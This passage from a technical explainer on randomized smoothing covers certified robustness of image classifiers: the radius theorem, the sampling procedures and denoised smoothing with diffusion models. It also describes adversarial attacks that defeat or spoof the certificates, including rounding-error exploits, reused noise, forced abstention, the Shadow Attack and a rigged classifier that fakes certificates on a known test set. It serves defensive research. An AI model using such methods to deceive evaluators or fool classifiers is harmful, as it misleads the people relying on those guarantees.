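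The smoothed classifier returns class A as long as this probability is above one half, which requires Φ⁻¹(pA) − d/σ to be above zero. This holds when d is less than σ · Φ⁻¹(pA), the radius in the theorem.

With σ at 0.5 and pA at 0.99, the smallest share that A can have after a change of length d is as follows.

| Length of the change, d | Smallest possible vote share for A |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% |
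| 0.5 | 90.8% |
| 1.0 | 62.8% |
| 1.163 | 50.0% |
| 1.5 | 25.0% |

In the last row, where the attacker's budget is 1.5, the vote share at x is no longer enough to prove that A wins. A may still win, because the real f is probably not the worst case.

With more than two classes, the proof also needs a limit on how much a rival class can gain. In the worst case, the rival class occupies a half-space on the far side of x′, and its share can rise to at most Φ( Φ⁻¹(pB) + d/σ ). The R in the general formula is the distance at which this rising share equals the falling share of A.

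The noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. Noise with σ = 0.5 moves a 224×224 color image an ℓ2 distance of about 194, while the certified radius in this example is 1.16. But nearly all of that distance is at right angles to the attacker's change, and only the part along the line from x to x′ affects the comparison between them.

The formula does not include image size, so a fixed radius might mean less on a larger image. Cohen and colleagues answer that larger images tolerate more noise. If a classifier first averages every two-by-two block of pixels, the noise is halved, so the defender can double σ and certify twice the radius. But the gain is smaller than it sounds, because the same visible change spread over four times as many pixels is also twice as long in ℓ2 distance.

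### What the proof does not use

The proof doesn't depend on how f works internally, so f can be a network of any design, a random procedure, or a network with a denoising step in front of it. The proof uses no gradients, so it holds whether or not an attacker can compute them. It also doesn't assume a particular attack, because the only property of a change that it uses is the length d. It holds even if the attacker knows the weights, the noise level and the whole procedure.

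Randomized smoothing worked on an ImageNet classifier because it only requires running f and counting its predictions. Other certificates at the time required analyzing the network layer by layer. According to Cohen and colleagues, the exact methods had not scaled past networks with about 100,000 activations (the values a network computes internally), and the more approximate ones depended on particular architectures or needed extensive adaptation to new ones.

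The proof requires the defender to add Gaussian noise of the stated σ to whatever image the attacker submits. It does not show that A is the right answer. If f classifies most noisy copies of a panda as "gibbon", g is wrong, but its certificate is still valid. Good results therefore depend on a base classifier that recognizes noisy images. Lecuyer and colleagues got almost no certified accuracy when they trained without noise, although the guarantee still held.

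### How tight the bound is

Cohen and colleagues prove in a second theorem that the radius R cannot be improved without more information. For any change longer than R, there is a base classifier with exactly the observed vote shares for which that change alters g's answer. With two classes, this classifier is the half-space from the proof. So a defender who knows only pA, pB and σ can certify g's answer against exactly the changes in an ℓ2 ball of radius R, which is why Gaussian noise suits ℓ2 budgets.

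The bound is also exact for some base classifiers. If f is a two-class linear classifier, which splits all images with one flat boundary, then g gives the same answers as f, and R equals the distance from x to the boundary.

For other base classifiers, the certified radius can be far smaller than the true one. Suppose that the input is a single number, σ is 1, and the base classifier returns "no" between −0.613 and 0.613 and "yes" everywhere else. At zero, "yes" gets about 54% of the votes, so the certified radius is about 0.1. But "no" gets its largest share of the votes at zero, so moving in either direction only adds votes for "yes". The smoothed classifier therefore returns "yes" everywhere, and no change to the input can alter its answer. Cohen and colleagues use this construction to show that the gap between the certified and the true radius can be unlimited.

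A defender needs more information about f to certify a larger radius. In *Double Sampling Randomized Smoothing*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2022) also count votes under a second noise distribution. In theory, one well-chosen extra distribution is enough to recover the exact radius for two classes. But it would have to cover precisely the region where f returns one of the classes, and nobody knows how to find that region for a neural network. Their practical version uses a distribution cut off at a fixed distance from the image. It certified larger radii than the standard method on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

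Another option is to limit how sharply f itself can change. The half-space jumps from one class to the other at its boundary. If the defender knows that f's scores cannot jump like that, the worst case is less severe. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) uses this to prove a radius that is always at least as large as the one without the limit. However, the proof covers only base classifiers for which such a limit has been established.

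### The same result as a speed limit

*Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) gives a second way to derive the radius. A function is Lipschitz with constant L if moving its input by a distance d never changes its output by more than L·d. Neural networks usually have very large Lipschitz constants, which is one way to explain why small changes to the input fool them.

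Smoothing imposes a limit whatever the constant of f. Let h(x) be the vote share of some class at x. The slope of h, in any direction, is at most

φ( Φ⁻¹(h(x)) ) / σ,

where φ is the height of the bell curve. *Robust Probabilistic Time Series Forecasting* (2022) includes the inequality for σ = 1, where it holds for any function with values between 0 and 1. With σ at 0.5, a vote share of 50% can change at a rate of at most about 0.8 per unit of distance, but a share of 99% at a rate of only about 0.05. Lopsided votes are therefore hard to shift at first.

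Applying Φ⁻¹ to the vote share evens out these rates, making every class's score Lipschitz with constant 1/σ. A change of length d can therefore lower the top class's score by at most d/σ and raise the runner-up's by at most d/σ, so the lead shrinks by at most 2d/σ. The lead at x is Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB), so it is guaranteed to last while d is less than (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)), which is the same R as before.

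This version works even when f outputs scores instead of choosing one class. *MACER* (2020) uses it to certify a classifier that averages the network's scores over the noise. This version also shows how smoothing relates to certified defenses that build networks from layers that cannot amplify changes in their input. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey of such networks, describes smoothing as a way to get a similar limit on output changes by averaging. A network with a built-in limit gives its answer and a certificate in one run. The output of a smoothed classifier cannot be computed exactly, so the defender has to estimate it by running the network on many noisy copies of the input.

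### PREDICT: estimating the answer

Cohen and colleagues give two sampling procedures, PREDICT and CERTIFY. PREDICT returns a class without a radius. It runs f on n noisy copies of the image and counts the votes for the two most common classes. It then computes how likely a gap at least this large would be if the two classes were equally likely. If that probability is at most α, a small threshold the defender chooses in advance, PREDICT returns the leading class. Otherwise it abstains.

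With 100 copies and α = 0.001, PREDICT abstains on a vote of 60 to 40, because a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven about 6% of the time. It returns the winning class when the vote is 70 to 30, since a fair coin gives a split at least that uneven less than once in 10,000 tries. The chance that PREDICT returns a class other than g(x) is at most α. Using more copies makes abstentions rarer.

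A certificate applies to g, but PREDICT only estimates g's output. Near the edge of the certified radius, A's vote share may be barely above one half. There, g still returns A but PREDICT may abstain, so an attacker who cannot change g's answer may still be able to cause an abstention. Cohen and colleagues note that a variant of the theorem could guarantee that A wins by a margin. For two classes, the same algebra gives the distance at which A's share could fall to 60%. With σ at 0.5 and pA at 0.99, that distance is 1.04, compared with 1.16 for a share of 50%.

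### CERTIFY: estimating the radius

CERTIFY returns both a class and a radius, or abstains. Its steps are:

1. Run f on a small number n0 of noisy copies, typically 100, and take the most common class as a guess at A.
2. Run f on n fresh noisy copies, typically 100,000, and count the votes for that class.
3. Calculate a lower bound on pA that is too high with probability at most α.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the class and the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

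The second step needs fresh copies because the winner of a small vote may have won by luck, and counting those votes again would overstate its share. A wrong guess in the first step does little harm. A class that is not the true winner has a share of at most one half, so its lower bound exceeds one half with probability at most α, and otherwise CERTIFY abstains.

CERTIFY avoids estimating pB separately by giving all the remaining votes to the runner-up. This cannot inflate the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues found that votes that do not go to the top class usually go to a single rival, so it shrinks the radius only a little.

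The bound in the third step comes from the 1934 Clopper–Pearson interval. It is the smallest vote share that would produce a count this high with probability above α. Suppose σ is 0.5, α is 0.001, and 99,000 of n = 100,000 copies vote for the top class, an observed share of 0.99. If the true share were 0.989, a count of 99,000 or more would occur in only about one run in a thousand, so the bound is about 0.989. Φ⁻¹(0.989) is about 2.29, so the certified radius is about 0.5 × 2.29 = 1.145. If the true share were known to be 0.99, the radius would be 1.163, so sampling error reduces it by less than 0.02.

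Other counts with the same settings give the following results.

| Votes for the top class | Lower bound on pA | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 50,300 | 0.498 | abstains |
| 60,000 | 0.595 | 0.12 |
| 90,000 | 0.897 | 0.63 |
| 99,000 | 0.989 | 1.145 |
| 99,900 | 0.9987 | 1.50 |
| 100,000 | 0.99993 | 1.91 |

The radius depends heavily on the last few percent of the vote. Going from 90% to 99% adds about half a unit of radius, roughly the same as going from 60% to 90%.

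The failure probability α accounts only for the chance that the random noise favored the top class and made the bound on pA too high. Nothing the attacker does afterward affects it. Voráček (2024) points out in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* that this probability applies to the procedure over many runs, not to an individual estimate once the defender has it. In the example with 99,000 votes, cutting α from one in a thousand to one in a million shrinks the radius by only about 0.01.

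### The ceiling on the radius

Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the certified radius is limited. The defender cannot conclude that pA is 1, because a share slightly below 1 could also have produced a unanimous vote. If the true share is p, the chance that n copies all agree is pⁿ. Setting this equal to α gives the lower bound p = α^(1/n), and so the largest radius that CERTIFY can return is

R = σ · Φ⁻¹( α^(1/n) ).

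With n = 100,000 noise samples and a failure probability α of 0.001, the largest radius that can be certified is about 3.8σ, or about 1.91 when σ is 0.5. The ImageNet results of Cohen and colleagues show this limit. At σ = 0.5, they certified correct answers on 29% of images at a radius of 1.5 and on none at 2.0.

More samples raise the ceiling very slowly. With α at 0.001, a unanimous vote must have at least the following size.

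| Radius | Unanimous votes needed |
|---|---|
| 1σ | 40 |
| 2σ | 301 |
| 3σ | 5,114 |
| 4σ | about 218,000 |
| 5σ | about 24 million |

Raising σ certifies a larger radius with less computation, because the largest radius that can be certified is a multiple of σ. But more noise hides more of the image, so f makes more mistakes and pA falls. A defender has to pick σ for the range of radii that matters most, and a later section gives the loss of accuracy.

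Part of the ceiling comes from the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is overly cautious when pA is close to 1. If the true pA is above α^(1/n), the interval's lower bound never exceeds it, so the failure rate is zero instead of α. Voráček replaces it with an interval that adds a random number to the calculation and fails with probability exactly α. This gives larger radii near the ceiling, where the standard method's results drop suddenly to zero.

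Voráček also removes the need to fix the number of samples in advance. Under the standard procedure, a defender may not check the votes partway through and stop if the result looks good, because each check is another chance to be misled by luck. The defender therefore runs all 100,000 copies even when the first few show that the image can't be certified. If 100,000 are too few, drawing more and testing again would break the guarantee. In one of Voráček's methods, the defender checks the votes only when the number of samples reaches a power of two, and allows a failure probability of α/(k(k+1)) at the k-th check. These probabilities add up to at most α however long the sampling runs, so the defender can stop at the first check that settles whether the image is certifiable at the chosen radius.

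## Why adaptive attacks do not break a certificate, and where its protection ends

The robustness figures for purifiers rested on attacks that had failed, so a better attack could overturn them. A certificate for a smoothed classifier rests on an argument with four premises:

1. The theorem covers every change shorter than the certified radius, including changes that nobody has found.
2. It uses only the vote shares of the base classifier f, so it does not matter whether an attacker can compute f's gradients.
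3. The defender draws fresh noise for every input, and the attacker cannot know the draw in advance.
4. The code computes what the theorem describes.

If all four premises hold, an attacker has to change a correctly classified image by more than the radius to get a wrong answer, apart from the small failure probability α. To succeed with a smaller change, the attacker has to make one of the premises false.

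### Gradients and memory

BPDA and EoT help an attacker search for a damaging change. A smoothed classifier is easy to attack with EoT because its randomness is Gaussian noise, which gradients pass through cleanly. Cohen and colleagues attacked their own ImageNet classifier this way, averaging the gradient over 1,000 noisy copies at each of 20 steps. Their attack worked at distances beyond the certified radius. No damaging change exists within that radius, so a better search cannot find one.

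The theorem puts one condition on f. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) points out that f may be random, but its answer on one noisy copy must not depend on earlier calls. The paper's counterexample is a base classifier that returns one class for its first million calls and the other class afterward. With about 100,000 calls per certificate, the first nine images would get unanimous votes and large certified radii. Every image submitted after the millionth call would get the other class, including unaltered copies of those nine.

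A more realistic example of a base classifier that breaks the condition is one that keeps adjusting its weights to recent inputs. To get a certificate, a defender has to freeze the model while sampling the votes, and the certificate applies only to the frozen version.

### Fresh noise and repeated queries

The noise has to be unpredictable. Suppose the input is a single number, σ is 0.5, and the defender reuses the same 100 noise values for every input. The classifier f returns "yes" everywhere except in 100 windows, each a millionth wide and 0.1 above one of the noise values, where it returns "no". With fresh noise, a copy almost never lands in a window, so g returns "yes" with more than 99.99% of the vote and a certified radius above 1.8. But an attacker who knows the 100 values can move the input from 0 to 0.1, well within that radius, and all 100 copies land in the windows and vote "no".

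The windows are artificial, but an ordinary network also has many adversarial examples close to any given noisy image. An attacker who knows the noise has to fool the network on only 100 particular images, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. A developer who fixes the random seed to make results reproducible could create this weakness by accident.

The failure probability is at most α, usually 0.001, even for an image the attacker designed, as long as the attacker chose it before the defender drew the noise. But this limit applies to each run separately, so the chance of at least one failure grows with the number of runs.

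Suppose an attacker moves a certified image almost to the edge of its radius, where the right class gets barely more than half of the votes. PREDICT will usually abstain there, but each resubmission gets new noise, so the wrong class has another chance to win the vote by luck. If that chance is at most 0.1% each time, the probability of at least one wrong answer in 1,000 resubmissions could be up to 63%.

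The risk of a wrong prediction from sampling error falls quickly inside the edge of the certified radius. If the right class keeps 60% of the vote, PREDICT with 100 noisy copies returns the wrong class less than once in ten million runs. For a clean image with 99% of the vote and σ = 0.5, the share can fall below 60% only in the last tenth of the radius, so an attacker who relies on sampling error has to use perturbations of that size.

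A defender who issues a million certificates can keep the chance that any of them is false below 1% by setting α to one in 100 million. This shrinks a radius of 1.145 only to about 1.13.

### Rounding errors

The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but computers round most numbers to a limited number of digits. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) showed in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* that rounding can make the computed radius slightly larger than the true one, so adversarial examples can exist in the thin shell between the two despite the certificate. Ordinary attacks rarely find these examples. PGD, for instance, takes steps far too coarse to find a change whose length is below the computed radius only in the thirteenth decimal place.

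The attack by Jin and colleagues first finds the shortest direction from the image to the classifier's decision boundary. It then makes a change in that direction as long as the computed radius, and tries many changes that differ from it only in their last digits. It succeeded on more than half of the tests with random linear classifiers, and on up to 15% with a neural network trained on handwritten digits. These rates count a change as inside the radius if its length is within the radius when computed by standard software. When they required the true length to be within the radius, the rates were lower but still above zero. In theory, all of these rates should be zero.

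Subtracting a small safety margin from the radius does not fix the problem in general, because the rounding error grows with the number of inputs and operations. An attack can still succeed against a radius reduced by 0.1. Jin and colleagues propose using interval arithmetic instead. The program carries a lower and an upper limit through every operation, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up, and reports a radius that is safe for the whole interval.

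Those attacks exploit errors in the computed radius. Voráček and Hein found a different problem in smoothing, which affects the noisy images themselves.

If a computer keeps three significant digits, adding noise of 0.0456 to a pixel value of 1.23 gives 1.2756, which it stores as 1.28. Adding the same noise to a pixel value of zero gives 0.0456, which it stores in full. The function f could subtract 1.23 from the stored number, add 1.23 back, and check whether the number has changed. The first copy goes from 1.28 to 0.05 and back to 1.28, so it is unchanged. The second goes from 0.0456 to −1.18 and then to 0.05, so it has changed. The check therefore gives f some information about where the copy started, but the theorem assumes that the copy's position is the only source of that information.

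Voráček and Hein ran this check in ordinary floating-point arithmetic, with a pixel value of 210/255 and σ = 0.5. All 100,000 noisy copies of 210/255 passed, but only 46% of the noisy copies of zero did. Smoothing therefore certified a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, although zero is only 0.82 away and gets the opposite answer. They deliberately used a simple statistical bound, and the standard one would have certified a radius of 1.9.

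The proof relies on overlap between the noisy copies of neighboring images, which can almost vanish on a computer. Voráček and Hein found that most pixel values have another value, at most 2/255 away, that could have produced fewer than 99% of the first value's noisy copies. If half of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image are changed in this way, the chance that a noisy copy of the original could also have come from the changed image is below 0.99 to the power of 1,536, or about one in five million.

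Voráček and Hein used this to build a classifier with fake certificates. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images sorted into two groups of classes, it has 100% certified accuracy at a radius of 3, yet every image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. The classifier needs only standard network layers. A company could combine it with a normal network, so that the product behaves normally on most images but gets excellent certificates on a test set the company knows in advance. They compare this to carmakers programming diesel cars to recognize an emissions test.

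An outside attacker would find this much harder to use, because the base classifier has to react to the last digits of its input. Voráček and Hein tested ordinary classifiers and found no substantial difference between the usual certificates and sound ones. They rightly note that the lack of a counterexample does not prove the usual certificates are sound. Their repaired procedure needs only a source of fair coin flips, and for images it takes about as long as the usual one. There is little reason not to use it, especially when the party that trained the model also reports the certificates.

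### Forced abstention

Near the edge of the radius, an attacker who cannot change g's answer can still make PREDICT abstain. Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25 abstained on 12% of ordinary images when it used 100 noisy copies of each, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000.

PREDICT abstains less often when it uses more copies, but the number it needs becomes impractical as the right class's share of the vote approaches one half. Suppose that α is 0.001 and an attacker has cut that share to 60%. PREDICT then abstains about 91% of the time with 100 copies, but only about 0.1% of the time with 1,000. If the attacker cuts the share to 51%, PREDICT abstains more than 99% of the time with 1,000 copies and needs about 100,000 to answer reliably.

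The harm from a forced abstention depends on what the system does next. If a person checks the image, the attacker has wasted that person's time and can do so again with the next image. If the system lets the image through, as a poorly designed content filter might, the attacker has succeeded without fooling the classifier. Certified accuracy on a test set doesn't measure this harm, because it concerns only g's answers.

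### Clean images and received images

Researchers usually compute certificates on clean test images whose correct labels they know. A certified radius of R then covers every altered version within distance R of the clean image.

In practice, a defender has only the image that arrives and doesn't know whether someone has altered it. A certificate of radius R′ for that image means that g gives the same answer to every image within R′ of it. If the original is within that radius, the attack did not change g's answer, but the defender cannot check whether the original is that close.

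The attacker also influences the radius of the received certificate. With σ = 0.5, a clean image that gets 99% of the vote has R = 1.16. For this image, the table gives the worst case after an attack, ignoring sampling error.

| Length of the attack | Smallest vote share at the received image | Smallest radius there | Does it always reach the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0% | 1.16 | Yes |
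| 0.5 | 90.8% | 0.66 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 76.6% | 0.36 | No |

In general, an attack of length d shortens the radius by at most d. The certificate computed on the attacked input therefore covers the original whenever d is less than half of R. If d is between half of R and R, the attacker can't change the label but may be able to make the certificate too short to cover the original.

A defender can turn this into a rule by choosing a budget ε and refusing every received image whose radius is below ε. For any attack within ε, an accepted answer is then the one g would have given to the original image. The rule causes more refusals, because only clean images with a radius of at least 2ε are sure to be accepted under attack. For ImageNet and ε = 0.5, the required radius is 1.0. Cohen and colleagues certified 37% of images as correct at that radius, using noise suited to it, compared with 49% at 0.5.

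Neither kind of certificate proves that a label is correct. On clean test images, testers can check correctness against their own labels. On a received image, the certified label can be wrong because g misclassified the original or because the original lies outside the certified ball. An attacker can also build an image from scratch, so there may be no original.

### Attacks beyond the radius

Cohen and colleagues ran CERTIFY on ImageNet images, kept the correctly classified ones, each with a certified radius R, and searched for adversarial examples at larger distances. They found one within 1.5R for 17% of the images and within 2R for 53%. So for at least 17% of these images, the true radius is less than 1.5 times the certified one.

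The other 83% may be robust at that distance, or the attack may have been too weak. The attack raised the network's average loss on noisy copies, which is related to the vote but not identical to it, and Cohen and colleagues say that effective attacks on smoothing are outside the scope of their paper. Their figures are therefore lower bounds on how often an attack beyond the radius can succeed.

Someone attacking a photograph usually has no reason to stay within the certified radius R. Brightening every value of a 224×224 color image by 8 steps out of 255 is hard to see, but it changes the image by about 12 in ℓ2 distance. Even at a noise level of 1.0, the largest in Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results, the certified radius can't exceed about 3.8. A uniform brightening probably wouldn't fool a classifier, but an attacker could make a different change of the same size that would.

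### Spoofed certificates

Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, used that room to obtain wrong answers together with certificates. They call their method the Shadow Attack, because it produces smooth, mostly colorless light and dark patches. For a wrong class c, the attacker looks for the change δ that minimizes

L(x + δ, c) + λ₁ · C(δ) + λ₂ · TV(δ) + λ₃ · D(δ).

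L is the network's loss for class c, averaged over 400 noisy copies, so minimizing it pushes the network to classify the copies as the same wrong class. The other terms keep the change δ inconspicuous. C is large if δ shifts the average level of a color channel, TV if neighboring pixels change by different amounts, and D if red, green and blue change differently. The λ weights balance the terms. The formula does not limit the ℓ2 length of δ. The attacker tries each wrong class in turn and keeps the best result.

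When the attack could change the three color channels separately, it found an adversarial example for every image on which the smoothed classifier did not abstain. A version limited to gray changes succeeded 98.5% of the time. The classifier labelled one ImageNet black swan as a hook. The table gives the average certified radius for unaltered and attacked images.

| Dataset | σ | Unaltered images | Attacked images |
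|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

Ghiasi and colleagues write that the attacked images have larger radii on average, but this is true in only five of the seven settings. On ImageNet with the two higher noise levels, the attacked images have clearly smaller radii. That may be partly because the attack tried only ten of the 999 wrong classes there, to save computation. The radii of the two groups overlap, so a defender who refused images with small radii would reject many genuine ones and still accept some attacked ones. On CIFAR-10, this rule would mostly favor the attacked images.

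The theorem holds in all of these cases. Two certified balls with different answers can't overlap, because g would have to give both answers to an image in the overlap. If the original image has a certified radius of 0.47 and the attacked one a radius of 0.65, they must be at least 1.12 apart. The attacker has moved the image out of the original's ball and into the center of another, and g gives the wrong answer everywhere in that ball.

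The problem is not limited to smoothing. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked CROWN-IBP, which certifies ℓ∞ changes by calculating, layer by layer, how far a change in the input can move the network's outputs. At a budget of 8/255, averaged over nine small networks, 33% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images got a certificate for a wrong label, while only 28% of the unaltered images got one for the right label. Training against attacks did not help either, since a smoothed classifier trained on adversarial examples had an average radius of 0.60 on unaltered images and 0.65 on attacked ones.

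*Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (Dimitrov, Singh and colleagues, 2020) uses the certificate to measure the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier. The larger the radius that CERTIFY returns for the wrong class around the attacked image, the stronger the attack. Dimitrov and colleagues collect ordinary adversarial examples for the base network, fit a box around them, and shrink the box until a verification program proves that the network misclassifies every image inside. On one CIFAR-10 network this took about two minutes and gave boxes with around 10^573 adversarial images. They report that the resulting examples were much more effective against smoothing than the attacks they started from.

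Certificates can also help an attacker find smaller adversarial changes. If g is right about an image with a radius of R, the attacker can skip every change shorter than R. Once the attacker has an image that g gets wrong, its certificate gives a distance the attacker can move back toward the original with the answer still wrong. *Et Tu Certifications* (2023) presents a method of this kind, the Certification Aware Attack. It produced the smallest change 74% more often than comparable attacks and cut the median size by more than 10%. Returning the radius with each answer therefore helps the attacker, though an attacker with the weights can compute the radius anyway.

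Ghiasi and colleagues say that their Shadow Attack does not invalidate the certificates, although their title suggests that certified defenses broke in the way purifiers did. Unlike Lee and Kim's attack on DiffPure, the Shadow Attack exceeds the perturbation budget, so it leaves Cohen and colleagues' 49% certified accuracy on ImageNet unchanged. The rounding results are more serious for the claim that smoothing has survived, because rounding errors led to false certificates within the stated radius. The theorem was still correct, but the usual code did not meet its conditions, so a strict guarantee requires the repaired procedure. Even the repaired procedure does not protect against an attacker who can make any natural-looking change, because most of those changes fall outside the ℓ2 ball.

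## Purification by denoising, with a certificate

A diffusion purifier such as DiffPure adds Gaussian noise to an image, removes the noise with a diffusion model, and classifies the result. Denoised smoothing repeats these steps thousands of times with fresh noise and computes a certified radius from how often each class is predicted. Better attacks lowered DiffPure's accuracy, but the guarantee of denoised smoothing doesn't depend on which attacks are tried, because it follows from an existing theorem by Cohen and colleagues.

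### The denoiser as part of the base classifier

The theorem applies to any function that takes a noisy image and returns a class. Let D be a denoiser and c an ordinary classifier. The defender defines

f(z) = c( D(z) )

for a noisy image z, and f is then a base classifier like any other. The proof carries over as follows.

1. The defender adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the received image. If an attacker has moved the image by a distance d, the cloud of noisy copies also moves by d and keeps its shape.
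2. D and c process each noisy copy and receive nothing else. However they work, they can't distinguish the two clouds better than the flat-boundary test in the proof.
3. The defender runs CERTIFY on f and gets a radius, as with any other base classifier.

The denoiser affects how useful the certificates are, not whether they are valid. If D turns every input into the same picture of a dog, all the votes go to "dog" and the certificate is valid, although the answer is wrong for every picture of a cat. If D returns a blur, the votes split among classes, so the radius shrinks or the procedure abstains.

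*Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) points out that its denoiser has an easier task than a purifier, because it only has to remove noise that the defender added from a known distribution. A purifier has to remove a change that the attacker chose and may have hidden anywhere in the image. The proof holds even if the attacker's change passes through the denoiser intact.

The argument fails if D also receives the image without the noise, as it does in GDMP, the purifier that pulls each denoised image back toward the input. The attacker's exact pixel values then influence the answer directly, and the overlap between the noisy clouds no longer limits their effect.

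### Denoisers for existing classifiers

Smoothing had previously needed a base classifier trained on noisy images. Salman and colleagues started from a ResNet-50 trained on clean ImageNet pictures. Smoothing it without a denoiser certified correct answers on 4% of images at an ℓ2 radius of 0.5, and putting a denoiser in front raised this to 33%. A ResNet-50 trained on noisy images reached 52% in their comparison (Cohen and colleagues' own figure was 49%). At a radius of 1.0, the denoiser raised certified accuracy from zero to 14%, compared with 39% for the network trained on noisy images.

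Salman and colleagues trained the denoisers in two ways. One minimizes the difference between the denoised image and the clean one. The other trains the denoiser so that the classifier gives the denoised image the same label as the clean image. The second method gave better certificates on CIFAR-10, but it needs gradients through the classifier, which customers of an online image service don't have. They therefore trained denoisers against other networks as stand-ins, and these denoisers still certified 31% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5. They also put denoisers in front of commercial image services from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai.

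### Diffusion models as denoisers

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the custom denoisers with a public diffusion model and trained nothing themselves. A diffusion model learns to recover an image x from

√α · x + √(1 − α) · noise,

where α falls as the number of noise steps grows. Dividing by √α gives x plus noise with standard deviation √((1 − α)/α). The defender therefore picks the step at which

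σ² = (1 − α)/α,

multiplies the noisy image by √α, and runs the model once. The model expects pixel values from −1 to 1, so noise of 0.5 on the usual scale from 0 to 1 counts as 1.0, and α is one half.

The ImageNet experiment combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with a 305-million-parameter classifier that labels 88.6% of clean images correctly. It used 10,000 votes for each of 1,000 images. The table gives certified accuracy in percent for each noise level.

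| σ | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 82.8 | 71.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 77.1 | 67.8 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.0 | 60.0 | 50.0 | 42.0 | 35.5 | 29.5 | 13.1 |

The zeros appear because 10,000 votes can certify a radius of at most about 3.2σ. The 71.1% at a radius of 0.5 was 14 points above any earlier certified result. Carlini and colleagues say that, up to a radius of 2, their method beats classifiers trained for smoothing, but in their own comparison DRT, which trains several networks together, is slightly ahead at 1.5 and 2.0. At 3.0, DRT certified 23.4% and their method certified 13.1%.

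On CIFAR-10, their classifier was correct with a certificate on 63.0% of images at a radius of 0.5 and on 32.1% at 1.0. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images raised these figures to 65.5% and 35.5%.

Running the diffusion model many times, as DiffPure does, gave worse results than running it once. Each ordinary denoising step adds a little new noise, which destroys information about the original image that the model then fills in with made-up details. The images look sharper, but the classifier classifies fewer of them correctly. When Carlini and colleagues used a sampler that adds no new noise, with 35 runs per image, a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on images with σ = 0.5 noise rose from 64.0% to 73.0%.

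They also tested why diffusion models make better denoisers than networks trained for the purpose. With a model trained only on noise of σ = 0.5, the classifier correctly identified 60.1% of images with that noise. With one trained on the usual wide range of noise levels, it identified 72.3%. The narrowly trained model gave only about 15% accuracy at both σ = 0.25 and σ = 1.0.

### Later versions

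Denoising is never perfect. If the diffusion model estimates the noise wrongly, the denoised image is

x + σ · ( true noise − estimated noise ).

The classifier then receives images unlike those in its training set, and this shift grows with σ for a given estimation error. *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness* (Jang, 2024) uses the classifier's confidence to find and exclude denoised images with hallucinated content, then fine-tunes about 1% of the classifier's parameters on the rest.

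Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, do the opposite by training on the hardest cases. For each training image, they use gradients to find noise that the diffusion model estimates badly enough to confuse the classifier. Their ImageNet results are the highest in the table below but come from only 100 test images, so a figure near 56% has a margin of error of about ten points. They also reran Carlini and colleagues' method with a smaller classifier and certified only 62% at a radius of 0.5, so part of their lead over that rerun may disappear with larger models.

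DensePure (2022) keeps the many denoising steps but repeats them for each noisy copy and takes a vote, which reduces the damage from invented details. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) compares earlier methods on ImageNet and lists DensePure first, with certified accuracy of 67.0% at a radius of 1.0 and 42.2% at 2.0.

All of these methods use one noise level for every image. The σ that gives the largest radius varies from image to image, but if σ is chosen separately for each image, an attacker's change can alter it. If the original gets σ = 1.0 and the altered image gets σ = 0.25, the votes on one are weak evidence about the votes on the other. *Towards Strong Certified Defense with Universal Asymmetric Randomization* (2025) warns that earlier methods that chose the noise this way may be unsound, because the proof assumes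 the same noise distribution at both images.

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) avoids the problem by also certifying the choice of σ. A smoothed model with fixed noise selects σ for the image, and its certificate shows that every altered image within some radius gets the same σ. A second smoothed model then classifies the image with that noise. The smaller of the two models' certified radii is valid for the whole system, and each certificate gets half of the allowed failure probability. The proofs have been formalized in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs.

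The table compares certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent. Sun and colleagues' row shows one system at all radii. The other rows use whichever noise level is best at each radius, although a deployed system would have to use a single noise level.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best classifiers trained for smoothing, by 2022 | 57.0 | 44.6 | 39.8 | 30.4 | 23.4 |
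| Salman and colleagues | 33 | 14 | 6 | – | – |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | 13.1 |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues (100 images) | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 29 |
| Sun and colleagues | 60.6 | 48.0 | 33.6 | 17.0 | – |

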